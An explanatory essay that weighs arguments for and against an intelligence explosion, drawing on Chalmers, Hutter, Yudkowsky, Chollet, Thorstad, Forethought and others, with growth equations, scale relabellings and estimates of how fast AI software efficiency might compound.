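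Chalmers's crucial assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer. If the gains instead start at 10% and halve with each generation, the total gain never reaches 22%.

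*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes a later version of the thesis from Chalmers, in which an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in what the system can design. If δ is a fixed amount, say 10 points from a start of 100, the score after 49 generations is 590, less than six times the original. Taking logarithms turns equal percentage increases into equal fixed increases, so both versions could describe the same machines.

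Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs an ability, such as programming, that lets machines build successors with more of it, and a link between that ability and others we care about, such as doing science. Its formal version still relies on ratios, because it requires that if one machine is ten times as good a programmer as another, the best programmer it can build is at least ten times as good as the best the other can build.

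This condition holds if a machine rated 10 can build one rated 20, and a machine rated 100 can build one rated 200. On a base-ten logarithmic scale, the first pair becomes 1 and 1.3, and the second becomes 2 and 2.3. The better programmer is then twice as good, but what it can build is only 1.77 times as good, so the condition fails. Every machine still builds a better one, though, and the scores rise past any limit. The restatement helps because programming has some natural units, such as the time taken to write a given program, but it still requires choosing a unit.

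### Three kinds of growth from one equation

A simple equation describes a machine that works on its own improvement:

dI/dt = k × I^p

I is the machine's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent p describes how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. With p = 1, a machine twice as intelligent gains intelligence twice as fast, so its percentage growth rate stays the same. The proportionality thesis implies p = 1 if every generation takes equally long. The percentage growth rate falls as intelligence rises if p is below 1, and increases if p is above 1.

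Here are three machines that all start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of 10% a year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With p = 2, 1/I starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year, reaching zero in year 10, when I becomes infinite. For any p above 1, if I starts at 1, it becomes infinite after 1 ÷ ((p − 1) × k) years. If p is 1.1, that takes 100 years, and after the first ten I has reached 2.87, compared with 2.72 for plain exponential growth. Researchers with a decade of measurements could easily fail to distinguish the two.

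### The same machine on other scales

The exponent p describes how a number grows, so it can change when the scale does. With p = 1, for example, I grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly, by 0.1 every year. The next table follows the machine with p = 2 and adds some invented feats and two other ways of scoring it.

| Year | What the machine can newly do | I | Natural logarithm of I | I ÷ (1 + I) |
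|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Design chips as well as the best human team | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Halve the cost of solar power | 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 8 | Cure Alzheimer's disease | 5 | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| 9 | Design a working fusion plant | 10 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| 9.9 | Design a probe that can reach another star | 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

On the last scale, the machine's score stays below 1 until year 10, when I becomes infinite. The fastest-growing of the three machines therefore only doubles its score in a decade. A logarithmic scale doesn't keep the score finite, because the logarithm of I also becomes infinite in year 10.

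The score in the last column, J, obeys the same equation as I, with the same p and k. Since 1/J equals 1 + 1/I, 1/J also falls by 0.1 a year, but it starts at 2. Someone who had seen only J would find that the equation fits perfectly and would predict that J will pass 1 in year 10 and become infinite in year 20. The two forecasts differ on whether the machine could still improve after year 10. That depends on whether it has anything left to get better at, not on the choice of labels.

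Some relabellings change p but always leave it on the same side of 1. Squaring every value of I changes p from 2 to 1.5, and taking square roots instead changes it to 3. More generally, replacing I with I^q changes p to 1 + (p − 1)/q. So if researchers could agree on which improvements count as equal multiplications, they would agree on whether growth was slower than exponential, exponential or faster, even if they disagreed about everything else on the scale.

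The first two columns of the table stay the same whatever scores anybody gives the machine. It designs the fusion plant a year after it cures Alzheimer's disease, and has done all five things within ten years. If people working without the machine would have needed 50 years for the same list, it has saved them about 40. The shrinking gaps between the feats are weaker evidence of acceleration, because somebody chose the list and could have picked evenly spaced feats.

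### Speed and the ceiling on intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can't exceed 1, which seems to rule out an explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) first considers a world consisting only of noughts and crosses. Perfect play is easy to learn and nobody can improve on it, so intelligence could not explode in that world however fast computers became. Perfect play also exists in chess, but it needs far more computation, so players can keep getting closer to it for a very long time.

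Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence rises steadily from 0 to a maximum of 1. Relabeling every score I as 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, and the program's score reaches infinity when its play becomes perfect. He considers this a mathematical singularity without a real explosion, because a program that scores 0.001 more on the original scale is only a tiny bit more intelligent.

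But Hutter also thinks small differences near the top may sometimes matter. Among nearly perfect agents competing for resources, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives, much as a split second can decide a race. He admits the analogy is weak, but it does show that the effect of intelligence on the world can depend on who else is competing, which no score for a single agent takes into account. He doubts that people are already close to the ceiling on intelligence, but can't rule it out.

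Speed is easier to measure than intelligence, because a computer that runs the same program in half the time is twice as fast. Chalmers gives an example that combines the two. Suppose each machine can, in two years of its own working time, build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first generation takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years.

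Nearly all of this explosion is in speed. After ten generations the machine is 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. It becomes 100 times as intelligent less than a millionth of a second before the four years are up, when it is running about 560 trillion times as fast as the original. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to stop the process at some point, and they would surely stop it before it reached that speed.

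Hutter argues that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion for anybody. If a simulated world and its inhabitants all speed up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the universe outside has slowed down. To people outside, events soon become too fast to follow and eventually look like noise. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a similar objection from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. The review also lists his complaint that nobody knows how to measure the intelligence that is supposed to explode.

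The dog is a poor model for a machine that can already do research. A competent scientist who thought a thousand times as fast could do a year's thinking in about nine hours, though her experiments might take as long as before.

### Do the returns diminish?

For Yudkowsky, the main question is how much extra thinking a machine gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he doesn't offer it as evidence about AI. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and their number doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. If the factor had been 1.0006 without counting those, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Small differences in a factor near 1 can therefore greatly change the speed of growth. But there is no way to count thoughts as physicists count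 neutrons.

Yudkowsky first presents the case against his own view, which is that in most interesting computing problems, performance grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. If a machine puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself, it gains log₁₀ 1,000, or 3 units of performance. If it then adds those 3 units to its work and puts in 1,003, the gain rises to only 3.001, so self-improvement stalls almost at once.

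This calculation adds performance to work as though they had the same unit. To calculate the feedback, we need to know how much more design work a machine can do when its performance rises by one point. Suppose ten times the work always raises performance by one point, and each point makes the machine twice as productive. A tenfold increase in work then leads to a 2-fold increase, followed by 1.23-fold and 1.06-fold increases, and the process dies away. With the same logarithmic returns, if each point makes the machine 20 times as productive, a tenfold increase leads to a 20-fold increase, then 49-fold, then 159-fold. Felten's argument from chess has the same gap, since rating points don't measure how good a player would be at designing chess programs.

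Yudkowsky's case for high returns relies partly on human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, even though the later step brought large practical gains. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It also concerns natural selection, and the improvements that are easy or hard for engineers may be quite different.

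Whether human intelligence has grown since then depends on what one means by intelligence. People's brains have changed little in 20,000 years, and some groups back then may have had brains 15 to 20% larger than today's average. Intelligence has hardly grown if it means an individual's mental ability, but it has grown enormously if it means the ability to achieve goals, because people have built up tools, knowledge and institutions without needing better brains. Hutter quotes estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once people farmed, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Economic output is on a ratio scale, so this is real hyperexponential growth.

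People can draw opposite conclusions from this record. If thinking is the main bottleneck to progress, machines that think better than we do will remove it, and growth will explode. If it is one bottleneck among many, along with mines, factories, power stations and scientific instruments, such machines will help much less. On that view, recursive self-improvement has been going on for centuries, since each generation of tools helps to make the next, and AI will continue it at roughly the present pace. The record shows how much can change while brains stay the same, but not what would happen if the thinkers improved too. Yudkowsky bases his case on that difference.

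In a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, François Chollet argued that there are many bottlenecks. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet says that our environment, not our brain, is now the bottleneck to our intelligence. He also argued that science has made roughly linear progress while using exponentially more resources. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves but says they don't usually explode, because improving one part makes another the bottleneck.

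Whether scientific progress is linear also depends on the unit of measurement. If judges find that physicists make about as many important discoveries per decade as they used to, progress is linear when measured by the number of important discoveries. The same discoveries might still have increased what people can do by a constant percentage each decade, which is exponential growth. Chollet's evidence that resources have grown exponentially is stronger than any evidence about whether the results have grown linearly or exponentially.

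In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky broadly accepted Chollet's description of recent science but blamed human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single machine in the same way. He may be right, but easy discoveries also run out, for machines as well as for people.

One of the main points of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is that research gets harder as the easiest discoveries are used up, much as the easiest fish in a pond are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by spending far more on research, while the productivity of that research fell 18-fold.

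Thorstad also explains why a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine tenths of the process becomes infinitely fast and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Neither this argument nor the one about fishing requires a unit of intelligence, since they concern costs and dates.

His argument from performance depends on the choice of units. He concludes from the five fields studied by Thompson and colleagues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it, but the gains in those fields are linear only in the customary units. His case is stronger when he asks people who equate intelligence with hardware to accept what follows from that view. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He argues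 that anyone who says this should explain what it means and why it would make a machine 33 million times better at designing machines.

Thorstad wrote that nobody had produced a plausible measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizons have since provided one, at least for software tasks. But they don't resolve his wider objection that growth would have to stay fast over many orders of magnitude. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated from past growth and predicted that the world's population would be infinite by 2026, but growth slowed, and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

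Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's evidence for proportionality. Chalmers argues that a small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Also, nobody has measured the difference between Turing and an average person, so we can't say that it was small.

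### Counting doublings of software

Asking whether self-improvement would accelerate doesn't require a measure of intelligence. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all the research that improves AI software while the amount of hardware stayed the same. It measures progress in doublings of software. In the simplest case, software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI researcher.

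In a toy example, one artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling requires three times as many papers from only twice as many researchers. If each doubling instead requires 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

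The result depends on r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. This is the earlier equation with software efficiency in place of I and p equal to 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 exactly when r is.

Forethought takes its estimates of r from research by Epoch AI on several kinds of software. The table applies these estimates to a case where the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant.

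| Kind of software | Estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% | 25 months |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% | 8 months |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 82% | 5 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 77% | 4 months |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | 61% | 2.5 months |

Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of these to advanced AI, and reports that preliminary work suggests r is at least as high for language models. But the estimate for vision ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values at which progress fizzles out. It also uses the number of researchers to approximate research effort, and measures training efficiency, while the toy example depends on how efficiently models run.

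Whether r is above 1 also matters less than one might expect over a limited period. With r at 0.8, growth slows continuously, but software still goes through ten doublings in about two years, making it 1,024 times as efficient.

Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible on fixed hardware, even with better algorithms. Forethought notes that a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments and that training a new model can take months, but it thinks more efficient experiments and shorter training runs could get around both obstacles. It estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. By Thorstad's arithmetic, if a tenth of that time goes on a step that can't be sped up, the doubling time can never fall below about 18 days, whatever r is.

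### From cheaper software to goals achieved

Software efficiency has a natural ratio scale when the task stays the same, because halving the computation it needs means the same thing at every stage. But most of the interest in AI comes from models that can do new things. Forethought counts a new ability as a doubling if it raises the AI's "cognitive output" as much as doubling its efficiency would. To apply this, somebody has to judge how many copies of the old model are worth one copy of the new one. There may be a sensible answer for routine programming, but there is none when the new model can prove a theorem that no number of old ones could.

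A value of r above 1 therefore directly implies only that the computing power needed for existing kinds of work would fall at an accelerating rate. To estimate what else the machines could do, we need to convert computing power into ability. On Ho and colleagues' scale, each tenfold increase in effective compute has added roughly 0.4 units of ability, so ten software doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would add roughly 1.2. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it corresponds to tasks about 80 times as long. A model that can now complete a task that takes a person a working week could then complete one that takes about a year and a half.

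This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that both exchange rates hold well beyond the data. Still, it shows that a thousandfold gain in software might look less dramatic when measured by what the machine can do. The speed would be unusual, since at r = 1.4 a gain slightly larger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take five months, and GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4.

Ability can accelerate even if it grows only with the logarithm of software efficiency. On that assumption, every doubling of efficiency adds the same 0.12 units to the ability score, so the score rises faster and faster if each doubling takes less time than the last.

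Genewein and colleagues leave open how computing power converts into capability, so they allow for anything from linear to exponential growth in capability even without self-improvement. Self-improvement could push growth above exponential or fade fairly quickly, and there is no earlier case from which to estimate the curve. They describe three ways self-improvement could happen. Machines could write better code and designs for their successors, produce knowledge and training data that later machines reuse, or specialise and divide up work, then use the resources saved to support more machines.

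Some of their forecasts don't need an exchange rate. If the computing cost of a fixed job falls fourfold a year, which they consider a conservative assumption, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. That would put some of today's most expensive achievements within almost anybody's reach, even if no machine became more capable than the best current ones.

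To improve themselves further, machines would need a way to tell whether a change had made them better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible barriers to self-improvement. People can judge a machine's work as long as they understand it, and a computer can check a proof or time a program, but nobody yet has a fast and reliable test of general ability for machines far beyond the human level. Such a test would only need to rank two machines correctly, but without it machines could keep changing themselves very quickly and not improve.
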